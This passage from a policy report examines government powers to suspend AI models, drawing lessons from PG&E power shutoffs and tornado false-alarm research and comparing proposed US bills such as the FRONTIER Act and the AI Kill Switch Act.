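The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E, treats such cuts as a last resort. Under its rules, utilities must warn customers one or two days ahead where possible, and again shortly before the cut. They must also open centres where people can charge their devices, and report within ten working days on why they cut the power and what alternatives they considered. In 2021, the commission penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of the 2019 cuts, most of which the company had already credited to customers' bills. The commission also stopped utilities from later charging customers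 for sales lost during a cut, until the utilities show that they are properly weighing the harm to the public. This gives utilities a financial reason not to cut power needlessly.

An AI developer loses money when it suspends a model, but a government that orders a suspension does not. If the government had to compensate customers for a shutdown that turned out to be unjustified, it would have a similar reason to be careful.

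PG&E also made its power cuts smaller by installing switches that could isolate part of a line. In 2019 it often had to black out a whole area to make a few dangerous miles of line safe, much as Anthropic had to cut off every user to exclude some of them. The equivalent for an AI model could be switching off one ability, such as writing code that exploits vulnerabilities, while leaving the rest of the model available. This would avoid the problem of identity checks, since users would not need to show passports. But it works only if the developer can block that ability reliably, which the government doubted in June.

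After a windstorm, PG&E's crews could look for branches that had fallen on the dead lines, and customers could see that cutting the power had probably prevented a fire. The evidence about Fable 5 is harder to interpret. No attack happened while the model was off, but perhaps none would have happened if it had stayed on.

### False alarms

If a government suspends several models and the danger never becomes visible, people may stop taking its warnings seriously. Research on tornado warnings is the best place to look for this effect, because about three-quarters of American warnings have been false alarms.

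Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The obvious explanation is that people there had stopped taking shelter, but the study did not observe what people did.

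Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether its residents said they would take shelter. Residents' estimates of that share did not correlate with the real one, and people can hardly lose faith in warnings because of a record they don't know. But surveys of what people say they do may miss a real effect.

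In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked people to decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but giving them the probability of frost made them follow it more often. A government that suspended a model could likewise give a rough estimate of how likely the danger was, so that a false alarm would look less like incompetence or a lie.

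Users cannot ignore an AI shutdown as they can a tornado warning. After false alarms, however, voters might support a law that removes the power to order shutdowns, and customers might move to models that no government can switch off. If each false alarm permanently drove away 5% of the remaining customers, about 23% would be gone after five, and a sixth shutdown, this time for a real danger, would not affect the models they use.

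### Models that nobody can recall

A shutdown affects only the copies of a model that the developer controls. If thieves had stolen Fable 5's weights before 12 June, they could have kept running it. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep running it, even if its developer and every government want it withdrawn. Stopping them would require their cooperation or a search of private computers around the world.

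Open-weight models also limit what shutting down a hosted model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were sound, the shutdown on 12 June took a work tool away from Legion's developers without taking any important capability from a hacker who had a copy of Kimi.

This limit also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages*). Developers of hosted models largely have this ability already, but those who publish their models' weights lose it as soon as somebody downloads the weights.

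### Who could order the next shutdown

The Commerce Department can try to use export controls again. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know the department has "tools at [its] disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing the government new models before release.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on advanced AI and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Refusing approval would be less disruptive than a shutdown, since no customer would depend on the model yet. The SAFE AI Act, a draft whose sponsors include Representative Don Beyer, would put government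 evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version, which Trahan has since revised, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* defines such risks to include a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary judgement, but would first have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that violating an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million a day.

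The Atlantic Council proposes rules of its own, and the table compares them with the July bill and the June order:

| | Who orders the shutdown | What they must find | Who else is involved | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce Secretary | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | No other department had to approve | Open-ended |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court, if the attorney general sues to enforce the order | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which is renewable |
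| Atlantic Council's proposal | Executive branch | Broad, ongoing harm, in writing | Congressional committees within 48 hours, and an appeal process | 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence |

None of these time limits would have shortened the June suspension, which lasted 19 days. Requiring a finding could have made more difference. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the June dispute would have been about whether Fable 5 could soon contribute to a catastrophe, and officials would have had to answer that question in writing before issuing a final order.

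Anthropic's own draft bill would restrict the government further. The company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to block, and only 9% of Americans in Verasight's survey thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

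Involving a court is still a sensible idea, whoever suggested it. In Morning Consult's February poll, Americans trusted an independent scientific or ethics board more than the military or AI companies to make decisions about AI, though only 22% chose it. Like such a board, a judge is independent of both sides, and can review secret evidence in private and publish whatever would not help an attacker. The main drawback is delay. A law could reduce the delay by letting the government suspend a model first and requiring it to convince a judge within a few days.
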